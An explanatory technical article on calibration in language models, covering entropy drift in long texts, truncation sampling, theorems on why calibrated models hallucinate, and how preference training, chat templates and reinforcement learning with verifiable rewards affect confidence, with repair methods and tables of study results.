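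Most unexpected tokens do no lasting harm. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) gives a formal account in which a single wrong token makes the whole text wrong only if the text must match its target exactly. If paraphrases count as correct, an error matters once the model has committed to a different meaning and cannot return to the intended one.

### Items seen once

Cao and colleagues use a simple model to predict how fast drift should shrink with more training data. The model stores counts of $m$ training tokens and generates text by drawing from them. Once it draws a token that appeared only once in training, it derails, and its entropy stays higher by a constant $C$. If the probability $q$ of derailing at each step is small, the expected entropy at step $t$ is about $H_0 + qtC$, where $H_0$ is the entropy before derailing, so it rises steadily. If $q$ is 0.0001,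 for example, about 10% of texts have derailed by the thousandth token.

The question is then how $q$ depends on $m$. Suppose the $i$-th most common token has probability $p_i = Z/i^a$, where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Such a power law describes word frequencies well, and a smaller exponent $a$ means that rare words make up more of the text. The expected share of training tokens that occur exactly once is

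$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_i m\,p_i(1-p_i)^{m-1}$$

A token with probability $p_i$ occurs about $mp_i$ times, so those that occur once mostly have probabilities near $1/m$. Setting $Z/i^a = 1/m$ gives a rank of $i = (Zm)^{1/a}$. The number of tokens around that rank also grows as $m^{1/a}$, and dividing by $m$ gives

$$q \propto m^{1/a - 1}$$

If $a$ is 1.5, the share falls as $m^{-1/3}$. If $a$ is close to 1, the share hardly falls, because a larger sample adds new rare words almost as fast as it repeats the old ones. Real language models do not draw isolated words, but Cao and colleagues suggest that ideas and phrases have similarly long tails.

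### What happened in 19 base models

To test the prediction, Cao and colleagues measured 19 base models from the Pythia, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, ranging from 410 million to 72 billion parameters. Each model continued 5,000 Wikipedia passages, 5,000 stories from an online writing forum and 5,000 solutions to programming problems. It received the first 128 tokens of each human text, along with any story prompt or programming problem, and wrote up to 1,024 more tokens.

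The log loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly as the texts went on, while the entropy of generated text kept rising. This entropy rose about as fast in large models as in small ones on both kinds of prose, but more slowly in the larger models on code.

| Text | Power-law exponent $a$ | Predicted scaling exponent | Measured, Pythia and Llama 2 | Measured, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
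| Wikipedia | 0.918 | 0.089 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Stories | 1.114 | −0.10 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Code | 1.5 | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

The scaling exponents, which measure how calibration error changes with model size, were about −0.05 overall for prose and −0.3 for code. At these rates, going from 0.5B to 72B parameters lowers the error by about 22% for prose and 78% for code.

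If error falls as $m^{-0.10}$, cutting it tenfold takes $10^{1/0.10} = 10^{10}$ times as much data, which is more text than any developer could collect. With an exponent of −1/3, the same cut takes 1,000 times as much data.

The agreement between prediction and measurement is encouraging but loose. It rests on only three datasets, two of which have nearly the same power law. The derivation also needs $a$ to be above 1. The predicted 0.089 for Wikipedia would mean that the share of tokens seen once grows with more data, which is impossible for a fixed distribution, so it is best read as "close to zero". The prediction concerns the amount of data, whereas the measurements compare models by number of parameters, and the two need not grow together. The Pythia models, for example, all trained on the same text. Cao and colleagues speculate that the newer families improve faster because their developers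 end pretraining with cleaner and less varied data.

### How far to truncate

Drift matters when choosing sampling settings. The usual remedy is truncation, which removes the least probable tokens before each draw and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Suppose five candidates for the next token have probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.06 and 0.04. Top-k sampling with $k = 2$ keeps the first two. Top-p sampling at 0.9 keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9, here the first three. Min-p sampling at 0.1 keeps every token with at least a tenth of the highest probability, here the first four. Lowering the temperature also makes improbable tokens less likely, but it doesn't remove any.

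All of these reduce entropy, but they also reduce diversity. If people use the fifth word 4% of the time, none of the three truncated samplers will ever produce it. Cao and colleagues measure the reduction in diversity by log loss on human text, which rises when a model gives too little probability to things people write. They tried temperatures from 0.8 to 0.95 and found that each reduced entropy and raised log loss. This is expected if temperature 1 is already close to the best for predicting human text, as it was for the base models Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested. The temperature that made entropy match log loss was similar across model sizes, so a larger base model needs about as much correction as a smaller one.

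Lost diversity matters most when someone draws many samples, for instance to choose the best of several answers or to create training data. It may not matter to a user who wants one readable article.

Instruction tuning, which is post-training on requests and good responses, makes the same trade. In experiments by Cao and colleagues, it lowered entropy and raised log loss, leaving the largest models with entropy below their log loss. This helps explain why chatbots can write long coherent texts even though their base models drift. The effect varied between model families, and in Llama 3 instruction tuning appeared to increase the calibration error, possibly because of a fault in the tokenizer settings. In a related result, *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models of about 70B parameters had 0.1 to 0.4 nats less entropy per token on their own text than on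 other models' text, while models of about 2B showed essentially no difference.

A model whose entropy is already low may gain nothing from truncation. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, tested 13 open models on maths and exam questions. Six lost 17 to 38 points of accuracy on the exam questions when the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, mostly because their output ran on to the length limit or never stated an answer. Truncation recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy. At 0.7 and 1.0, which cover most default settings, it did not improve the models that were stable across temperatures, but with only 50 questions per task, the study could not rule out a gain of up to 9 points. The choice of truncation method may also matter less than advocates of particular methods suggest. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025) re-examined human ratings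 of min-p and found no advantage over plain or top-p sampling in quality, diversity or the balance between them.

### Calibrating without losing diversity

In principle, a model can be entropy calibrated without any increase in log loss. Braverman and colleagues showed this by applying a temperature to whole texts instead of single tokens:

$$q_\alpha(y) = \frac{q(y)^{1+\alpha}}{Z_\alpha}$$

where $Z_\alpha$ makes the probabilities of all texts add up to one. The log loss of the new model is $(1+\alpha)\,E_p[-\log q] + \log Z_\alpha$, and its slope in $\alpha$ is

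$$E_{y \sim p}[-\log q(y)] - E_{y \sim q_\alpha}[-\log q(y)]$$

The slope is zero where the log loss is lowest, so the two averages are equal there. Multiplying both by $1+\alpha$ and adding $\log Z_\alpha$ turns them into the new model's log loss and its entropy, which are therefore equal too. The new model's log loss is no higher than the original's, because $\alpha = 0$ gives back the original model.

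$Z_\alpha$ is hard to compute because it is a sum over every possible text. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are more than $10^{4000}$ texts of 1,000 tokens.

Cao and colleagues replace this sum with an adjustment to each token:

$$q'(y_t \mid y_{<t}) \propto q(y_t \mid y_{<t})^{1+\alpha_t}\, e^{-\alpha_t H_t}$$

Here $H_t$ is the future entropy, the model's expected uncertainty over the rest of the text after $y_t$. Suppose two tokens are equally probable, but one leads to continuations with 10 nats more entropy. With $\alpha_t = 0.05$, that token gets about 0.61 times the probability of the other, whereas ordinary temperature scaling would leave them equally probable.

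The procedure works backwards from the last token, choosing each $\alpha_t$ to minimise log loss and then training predictors of future entropy for the step before. Cao and colleagues prove that, if the predictors are accurate, the resulting model is nearly entropy calibrated and has no higher log loss than the original. The proof shows that the loss of diversity is avoidable, but nobody could run the procedure as written because it needs a separate predictor for every step and every candidate token. For 1,000 steps and a vocabulary of 50,000, that is 50 million predictors, each needing training data made by repeated sampling.

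Nakkiran and colleagues found good calibration on short answers when a model could predict its own answer in advance. In a long text, the model would similarly have to predict how uncertain its own continuation will be, which may be why pretraining alone does not remove the drift.

Looking only a few tokens ahead takes less computation. Ahmed and Singh (2026), in *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning*, looked four tokens ahead, and only for candidates that could still be selected. The entropy of the generated text closely followed its target. A judge model rated the resulting stories above min-p stories in 58% of comparisons, and the stories overlapped less with one another. On grade-school maths, accuracy was 85.4%, against 79.3% when always taking the most probable token. All the maths scores are multiples of 1/82, so the test probably had 82 questions, which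 would make the gap five questions.

### Why calibrated models make up facts

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, prove a theorem about false statements that also involves items seen once. The theorem concerns arbitrary facts that no rule can predict, such as who ate what for lunch last Tuesday. A model hallucinates when it generates a plausible but false statement of this kind. They call a model calibrated if the statements to which it gives probability $z$ have an average frequency of $z$ in natural text.

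The theorem assumes ideal conditions. The training set consists of $n$ independently drawn documents, each with at most one such fact, and all the facts are true. The model generates without a prompt. False statements vastly outnumber true ones, by a factor of at least $e^s$. Finally, once the training data are known, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true and has the same expected frequency. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

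$$\text{hallucination rate} \ge \widehat{MF} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{3e^{-s}}{\delta} - \sqrt{\frac{6\ln(6/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $\widehat{MF}$ is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by $n$.

Facts seen once matter because they can be used to estimate how many facts are still unseen. If we draw one more document, it contains a new fact exactly when that fact occurs once in the enlarged set of $n+1$ documents and occurs in the last one. Any document could equally well have come last, so the expected chance of a new fact equals the expected share of facts seen once among $n+1$ documents. This reasoning goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good. A calibrated model has to give unseen statements about as much probability as they have in natural text, but it cannot distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and nearly all are false.

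Suppose that there are 10,000 documents, half of which contain a fact that appears in no other document, and that there are a million false statements for every true one. With $\delta = 0.01$, the last two terms are 0.0003 and 0.062, so a perfectly calibrated model would hallucinate in at least 44% of its statements. The bound cannot be much higher in general, because Kalai and Vempala also construct a nearly calibrated model that hallucinates at a rate of at most $\widehat{MF}$.

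Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, trained simple word-pair models on 10,000 film records. As the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50%. They then deliberately miscalibrated models by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples, which reduced hallucination by up to 40%. In fine-tuned language models, the reduction was significant in six of eight settings.

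### What the theorem leaves open

Kalai and Vempala do not conclude that every language model must hallucinate. Their bound does not imply errors on facts that appear many times in training, such as the titles of well-known books, or on arithmetic, where a model can learn the rule. Errors in these cases need another explanation, such as limited model capacity. Real documents also contain many related facts, which could lower the true minimum hallucination rate.

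The theorem also does not require a calibrated model to be confident in what it makes up. A model asked for a birthday it has never seen might give each date a probability of about 1/365. Those probabilities are reasonable, and the model's semantic confidence is low. The false statement appears when a program draws one date and presents it as the answer.

Miscalibration alone does not prevent hallucination. Under similar assumptions, Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove that a model which gives substantial probability to statements outside its training data will very probably hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. More training data cannot remove the problem as long as the model still gives such statements substantial probability. A model that only repeats its training text avoids hallucination but cannot write anything new.

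A model can also avoid errors by saying "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extend the bound to prompted models that can give this reply. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in pretraining, they expect a base model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The bound still subtracts miscalibration, so it allows a poorly calibrated model to make fewer errors. A model that always abstains, for example, makes no errors but is badly miscalibrated as a predictor of text. They therefore call hallucination inevitable only for base models. A program with a database of answers and a calculator could answer the questions those cover and abstain on the rest.

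Abstaining does not supply the missing facts, so questions that depend on them go unanswered. *Answer or Abstain* (2026) studies scoring rules under which answering is worthwhile only when the probability of being correct exceeds a threshold. It proves that when this threshold is at least one half, a learner that never answers wrongly achieves the best possible worst-case score. Post-training can move a model towards abstaining rather than answering wrongly, although Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks which give no credit for abstaining discourage this.

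## GPT-4 and other models before and after preference training

In March 2023, OpenAI published two reliability diagrams in its *GPT-4 Technical Report*. Both covered the same subset of MMLU questions and used the probabilities that GPT-4 assigned to the four lettered options. The base model's points lay almost on the diagonal, with an ECE of 0.007. After post-training, ECE was 0.074, about ten times as high. Both figures look small partly because they count all four options, including the many to which the model correctly assigned low probabilities.

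The report did not explain the change. GPT-4 is now an old model, so the diagrams don't show how well current models are calibrated, but they made the effect of post-training widely known. Kadavath and colleagues had seen a similar effect in Anthropic's models in 2022, and setting the temperature to 2.5 removed most of it.

### Why rewards sharpen probabilities

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example responses. Preference training comes next. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to give the preferred response a higher score. They then train the language model to write responses that score well, often with the proximal policy optimization (PPO) algorithm. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly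 on the compared pairs, without a separate reward model.

Imitation uses the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining, so the model still minimises this loss by matching the frequencies in its data. But if one answer always scores higher than another, a model that only maximises reward should always give that answer, whether 51% or 99% of people prefer it.

In practice, developers add a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. If $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $r$ the reward and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty, the best possible model is

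$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the starting model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each, and 70% of people prefer the first. A reward model trained in the usual way represents this as a reward difference of log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. With $\beta = 1$, the trained model would give the first answer a probability of 0.7, matching the share of people who prefer it. With $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting for DPO, the odds become $(7/3)^{10}$, or about 4,800 to 1. Training usually stops short of this optimum, but it moves the model toward it.

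Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, call this preference collapse. They argue that a model that has learned to put nearly all its probability on one of two responses also puts nearly all of it on one of four lettered options in an exam question, whether or not that option is right. The four post-trained models they studied, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, had ECEs of 0.14 to 0.20 on a mixture of exam questions. But they chose these models because they were badly calibrated, and left out Meta's own post-trained Llama-3.1-8B because its calibration was decent, so their figures do not show how much preference training typically harms calibration.

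Nakkiran and colleagues compared three models from one lineage to separate the effects of imitation and preference training: the base model Mistral-7B, a version trained to imitate example responses, and that same version after DPO. They measured semantic confidence on open-ended answers. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. Their theory predicts this result because DPO is the only one of the three training stages that does not use a proper scoring rule. However, the comparison covers only one lineage, and the training data changed along with the loss.

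### What reward models prefer

Sharper distributions can explain overconfident token probabilities, but a chatbot's stated confidence may also be affected by the reward model used in training. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang et al., 2025) tested whether reward models score responses higher just for stating high confidence.

They took about 3,000 pairs of responses from RewardBench, a standard test of reward models in which one response in each pair is known to be better. They added a line to the end of each response giving a random confidence score, from 7 to 10 for high confidence or 0 to 3 for low. A prompt at the start explained the scale. They then counted how often each reward model gave each response in a pair the higher score. The table shows two ordinary reward models, ArmoRM and one from the OpenRLHF project, and a DPO model, Tulu 2, whose training implicitly defines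 a reward.

| Comparison | ArmoRM | OpenRLHF | Tulu 2 DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better against worse response, no confidence given: chose the better | 92% | 83% | 75% |
| Same better response twice: chose high confidence | 97% | 97% | 60% |
| Same worse response twice: chose high confidence | 87% | 94% | 59% |
| Better response with low confidence against worse with high: chose the worse | 59% | 52% | 36% |

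The third row shows the bias, since the reward models prefer high stated confidence even when the response is poor. Preferring it on a good response is reasonable. With ArmoRM, the added line reversed the preference in most pairs. The DPO model had a much weaker bias. The experiment used numbers attached at random, so it does not directly show how reward models treat ordinary hedging such as "I think" or "probably".

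It is less clear how much this bias harms the finished models. On a set of commonsense questions, existing preference-trained models gave mostly high confidence scores, while their imitation-trained predecessors gave a wider range of scores. Leng and colleagues also trained Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B with PPO and wrote that this worsened calibration. Yet in their results, ECE was lower after PPO in 13 of 24 comparisons.

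Rising accuracy explains some of these improvements. When Llama3-8B reasoned through GSM8K problems, PPO raised its accuracy from 55% to 74% and lowered its ECE from 0.437 to 0.257. A model with 100% confidence in every answer would have had ECEs of 0.452 and 0.261 at those accuracies. Llama3-8B's confidence was therefore close to 100% on every problem both before and after PPO, and its ECE fell because more of its answers were right.

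Leng and colleagues tried two corrections. One retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence on better responses and low confidence on worse ones. The other leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward during PPO. It removes the stated confidence from the response, scores the rest as $\hat r$, and compares that with a running average $\bar r$ of recent scores. With the stated confidence $s$ rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the new reward is

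$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

A response that scores one point above average gains another point if it states full confidence and loses one if it states none. For a response one point below average, the gain and loss are reversed. This method doesn't need labelled answers, but it has to use the reward model's quality score as a proxy for correctness.

On the commonsense questions, this second correction lowered Llama3-8B's ECE from 0.173 to 0.046 when the model answered directly. The stated confidence was closer to the average accuracy, but the AUROC stayed at 0.58, so the confidence was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

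### The chat format

Post-trained models normally receive their input in a chat template, which marks the user's and assistant's turns. Earlier comparisons gave base models plain text and post-trained models the template, so either the training or the format could have caused the difference in calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues separated the two by also giving the post-trained models plain text. The table shows ECE for the probabilities of the answer letters on MMLU.

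| Model | Base | Post-trained, plain text | Post-trained, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

On average, post-training added 0.131 to ECE and the template added another 0.027, about a sixth of the total increase. The shares varied widely between model families: the template added about as much as training did in the two Llama models, but almost nothing in the smaller Qwen model.

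When the researchers instead asked for P(True) on each option, average ECE rose from 0.096 to 0.272 with post-training and to 0.288 with the template. The template improved calibration in three of the six models, so its effect depends on the confidence measure, but post-training raised ECE in every model on both measures. These models went through several kinds of post-training, so the comparison cannot show how much of the increase came from preference training.

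### Judging an answer as one's own

A chat template also records who gave an answer, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that this affects a model's confidence even when the answer is the same. They showed each post-trained model a question with one of its four options as the answer, placed either in the assistant's turn or in the user's message, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. They repeated this for all four options, so three-quarters of the answers attributed to the model were wrong, and many were ones it would not have chosen.

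Attributing an answer to the model instead of the user raised the model's average confidence in it by 15.8 percentage points for P(True), 18.1 for stated percentages and 26.8 for verbal labels such as "very high". Exactly one of the four options is right, so the model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, the total was between 135% and 243% when the answers were attributed to the user, and between 198% and 315% when they were attributed to the model.

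Average ECE was also higher on free-form answers when the answer was in the model's turn, by 0.06 to 0.18 on GSM8K, TruthfulQA and a version of MMLU without answer options. For GPT-5.2, the only commercial model in the study, the stated percentages on MMLU were 0.112 higher on average and their ECE was 0.087 higher.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats the fact that it gave an answer as evidence that the answer is well founded. They recommend presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking for confidence. This needs no training, and on MMLU it reduced the ECE of stated percentages by 0.179 on average. Average confidence fell by almost the same amount, 0.181, so the method seems mainly to lower the stated percentages. It should therefore make calibration worse where a model is already underconfident.

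A related experiment measured both a model's confidence and whether it kept its answer. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. A second prompt gave advice attributed to another language model, stated that model's accuracy, and let Gemma change its answer. The adviser was fictitious, so the researchers could choose its advice and its stated accuracy, from 50% to 100%. The second prompt either showed or hid Gemma's first answer.

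Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. It never changed a visible answer when the advice agreed with it or was blank. The same model had produced the first answer from the same question, so showing it should have added little evidence.

The experiment also allows a comparison with ideal reasoning. Suppose a model gives option B a probability of 0.8, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time chooses A. By Bayes' rule, the probability of B should fall to

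$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.8}{0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.2} \approx 0.63$$

so B is still the better choice. If the adviser agrees, the probability should rise to about 0.90. Kumaran and colleagues report that models gave much more weight to opposing advice than to supporting advice, in a way that departs from this rule.

These findings are compatible with the own-answer effect, because an answer that only appears in the user's message does not contradict the model, while advice for the other option does. A model can therefore be overconfident when nobody questions its answer and underconfident after someone disagrees with it. Calibration measured on single questions may not carry over to a conversation where the user argues back.

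### Hard tests and easy tests

Whether a post-trained model is overconfident also depends on how hard the questions are. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) registered their planned analyses, then tested 11 models on six sets of questions. The models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, included GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Their stated confidence averaged 88%, and their accuracy averaged 79%.

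The average combines overconfidence on some tasks with underconfidence on others. The models were overconfident when solving logic puzzles from the US law school admission test, of which they got 58.6% right, and when judging whether a supplied answer was a hallucination. On easier science and reading questions, all but the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, were underconfident.

Logic puzzles and science questions differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval in which only the difficulty changes. The test gives the model a person's sex and an age they have reached. The model guesses the person's age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. It is easy to guess within 20 years when the person is a man who has reached 80, but hard to guess within one year for almost any person described.

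US life tables supply the true probability. If the guess is $k$ and the allowed error is $r$ years, it is

$$\sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i\, q_i$$

where $S_i$ is the chance of surviving from the given age to age $i$, and $q_i$ is the chance that someone who reaches age $i$ dies at that age. The researchers can therefore compare each stated confidence with a known probability instead of a single right or wrong outcome.

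The models' stated confidence rose as the allowed error increased, but by less than the true probability did. With an allowed error of one year, their stated confidence averaged 34.2%, while the true probability was 9.6%. At 20 years, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%.

The models differed much more in calibration than in the quality of their guesses. The five models marketed as reasoning models averaged a score of 54.2% and an ECE of 0.037, while the six chat models averaged 52.8% and 0.150. The correlation between stated confidence and true probability averaged 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the others. Claude Haiku 3 stated nearly the same confidence regardless of difficulty, averaging 80% against a score of 53%. The models may have seen the life tables in training, which could have helped some more than others.

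Psychologists have long known this pattern in people as the hard-easy effect. It can arise without any general tendency to overconfidence, because if confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, it changes less than accuracy does as questions get harder or easier. Michael and colleagues call the finding new for AI, although *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) had already compared models' confidence with their accuracy at three levels of difficulty.

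Some tests find overconfidence even on easier tasks. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) compared 12 models on standard and hard tasks. Stated confidence exceeded accuracy by an average of 0.20 on the standard tasks and 0.42 on the hard ones, and the gap grew for every model. Only the Claude model was underconfident on the standard tasks, by 0.025. The standard tasks may still have been hard for the smaller models.

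Semantic confidence shows a similar contrast. When the post-trained models tested by Nakkiran and colleagues reasoned before answering, they were underconfident on grade-school maths and overconfident on the harder competition problems.

These comparisons do not show that preference training causes the hard-easy effect, because they do not follow the same models before and after training. They do show that applying the same correction to every task may fail, since lowering every confidence by ten points would improve calibration on the logic puzzles but worsen it on the science questions.

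### Repairs in and out of domain

Temperature scaling is the usual first correction for poor calibration. Kumaran and colleagues needed a temperature of 3.3 for Gemma 3 12B on their latitude questions, which turns a probability of 0.99 on a two-option question into 0.80. But the best temperature for one set of questions may be wrong for another.

Xiao and colleagues instead changed the model, using a method they call calibration-aware fine-tuning. Its basic form is ordinary training on exam questions and their correct answers, with cross-entropy loss on the answer letter. This loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily, since it is 4.6 when the model gives the right letter a probability of 0.01 and only 0.69 when it gives 0.5. Cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, so the method restores the kind of objective that preference training had departed from.

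The repaired model was fine-tuned on 3,000 questions from three exam sets. It was tested on other questions from the same sets and on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions that was not in the training data. Fine-tuning also raised accuracy slightly. GPT-4 preferred the repaired model's responses to the original's in 46% to 62% of cases, so the benefits of preference training seem to have survived.

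Adding the question text to the loss raised accuracy further, from 62% to 83% for a Llama model, but ECE was 0.090 instead of 0.024. Xiao and colleagues argue that above some level of accuracy, a model cannot be perfectly calibrated. This can only be a limit on what a particular network learns, since a model that gives every answer a confidence equal to its average accuracy has zero ECE at any accuracy.

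Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, proposed a third repair, which trains at two levels. The inner level trains the model on correct answers while applying adjustable multipliers and shifts to its logits. The outer level chooses those adjustments to make the model's predictions on separate questions as spread out as possible, without using their answers. Spreading out the predictions counteracts overconfidence, and the inner level is meant to stop this from going so far that the model forgets what it knows.

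The outer objective does not measure whether confidence matches accuracy, and it always favours more uncertainty. The researchers chose the settings for each method by the lowest ECE, subject to a limit on lost accuracy, so the correct answers still helped determine where the process stopped.

Jin and colleagues tested the same four models as the 2025 study, but with a larger change of domain. For the out-of-domain test, they fitted each repair on Alpaca, a set of general instructions and responses, and tested it on exam questions. The table gives the average ECE of the four models in each study.

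| Repair | 2025, in domain | 2025, out of domain | 2026, in domain | 2026, out of domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 0.080 | 0.076 | 0.042 | 0.170 |
| Calibration-aware fine-tuning | 0.045 | 0.042 | 0.241 | 0.183 |
| Two-level training | not tested | not tested | 0.138 | 0.078 |

Without repair, average ECE was 0.174 in domain and 0.118 out of domain in the 2025 study, and 0.171 out of domain in the 2026 study. In the 2026 study, temperature scaling was the best method when the fitting and test questions matched, beating two-level training on all four models. When it was fitted on Alpaca, calibration did not improve on average. It improved for two models and worsened for the other two, with the Llama model's ECE rising from 0.178 to 0.251.

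The results for calibration-aware fine-tuning conflict, so the method appears sensitive to how it is applied. Its in-domain ECE was between 0.02 and 0.07 in the first study but about 0.24 for every model in the second, even though the two studies share several authors. Calibration may have been worse in the second study because it trained the models more intensively. Fine-tuning raised their accuracy by 5 to 12 points, compared with 1 to 4 points in the first study, and fitting the training questions more closely could have made the models overconfident again.

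Two-level training had the lowest average ECE out of domain, but it lowered the Mistral model's accuracy on the exam questions from 59.8% to 51.6% and the Llama model's score on a set of general language tests by almost six points. Results for these two models also varied noticeably between repeated runs.

Jin and colleagues also tested the methods on free-form answers, training on one set of factual questions and testing on TriviaQA. They measured calibration using semantic confidence. Before any repair, the models had an average ECE of 0.085. Two-level training lowered it to 0.067, but calibration-aware fine-tuning, which was developed for multiple-choice questions, raised it to 0.111 even with its best settings.

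Someone with labelled questions from the intended use can start with temperature scaling, which takes little compute and leaves accuracy unchanged. Without such questions, none of these methods is a safe default, because the model was sometimes better calibrated before it was adjusted.

### What developers publish

Developers of commercial models give users little help in checking any of this. A 2026 review by Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in nine recent technical reports. They describe their sample as illustrative. Other developers may report calibration, and those behind these nine reports may measure it without publishing the results.

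Outside researchers cannot easily repeat OpenAI's 2023 comparison on other commercial models, because it required the base model, which developers rarely release, and the token probabilities for the answer letters. Michael and colleagues could not get token probabilities from o3 and got no usable ones from DeepSeek's models.

Even where token probabilities were available, they were hard to interpret because the models reasoned before answering. Once the reasoning has named option C, the model gives the letter C a probability close to 1, even if the reasoning was doubtful. Researchers can still ask a model to state its confidence as a percentage or sample its answer repeatedly, but for most commercial models only the developer can measure what post-training changed.

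## Reasoning models rewarded for right answers

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer. Developers train them largely by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which needs a program that can check final answers but no human preferences. The model attempts a maths problem several times, and the program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes the tokens of successful attempts more probable and those of failed attempts less probable.

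A common algorithm for this is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares attempts at the same question. It subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If six of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.433. Each right attempt then gets a weight of 0.58 in the update, and each wrong one a weight of −1.73.

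### Why this reward favours certainty

Suppose a model meets questions with two possible answers, and nothing in the text tells it which is right. The first answer is right 70% of the time. If the model gives the first answer with probability $a$, its expected reward is

$$0.7a + 0.3(1-a) = 0.3 + 0.4a$$

which keeps rising until $a$ is 1. A model that matches the frequencies, with $a = 0.7$, earns 0.58, while one that always gives the first answer earns 0.7. Cross-entropy, by contrast, is lowest at 0.7. Preference training has a similar pull towards certainty, but there a penalty usually keeps the model near its starting point. Many RLVR developers leave that penalty out.

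Certainty does no harm on the maths problems used in training, because each has a fixed answer and a model that always gives it is both accurate and calibrated. But Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that extreme probabilities learned on one question carry over to similar questions, where the same response may be wrong. A 0/1 reward gives a model no reason to keep probability on an answer that is less likely to be right. The paper also offers a proof that the best policy under this reward puts all its probability on a single right response, but this overstates the case, since a model that spreads its probability over several right responses gets the same reward.

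This reward does not depend on the model's stated confidence. A right answer earns 1 whether the model says it is 99% or 50% sure, and a wrong guess scores no lower than "I don't know".

### How much damage RLVR does

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on maths problems, and its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. ECE for the token-based confidence still fell, from 0.311 to 0.248 on average over five sets of competition and other maths problems, because accuracy rose from 49.0% to 60.4%. But confidence became worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. AUROC fell from 0.796 to 0.749 for token-based confidence and from 0.609 to 0.532, which is close to chance, for stated confidence.

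They also calculated a version of ECE that counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, to isolate overconfidence. It rose from 0.312 to 0.362. Under their definition, it cannot exceed the full ECE, but 0.362 is higher than the full ECE of 0.248, so they probably averaged over only the answers in those bins.

The effect is easier to see when a model moves to a new subject, because rising accuracy does not hide it. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and tested it on six other question sets. Accuracy on those sets barely changed, from 53.3% to 53.9%, but the ECE of stated confidence rose from 0.40 to 0.46, the same as for a model with that accuracy that always stated 100% confidence. AUROC was 0.50, so stated confidence did not help distinguish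 right answers from wrong ones.

*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) compared RLVR with supervised fine-tuning on the same tasks. The experiments used three Qwen3 models and measured confidence as the probability of the answer token. Supervised fine-tuning trained the models to give the right option immediately. Under RLVR, the models reasoned first and were rewarded for choosing the right option. The table shows accuracy and ECE on commonsense questions like those in the training data.

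| Model | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 67.5%, 0.299 | 68.6%, 0.074 | 73.7%, 0.244 |
| Qwen3-4B | 77.0%, 0.210 | 79.1%, 0.088 | 81.8%, 0.170 |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.5%, 0.168 | 81.3%, 0.060 | 83.8%, 0.148 |

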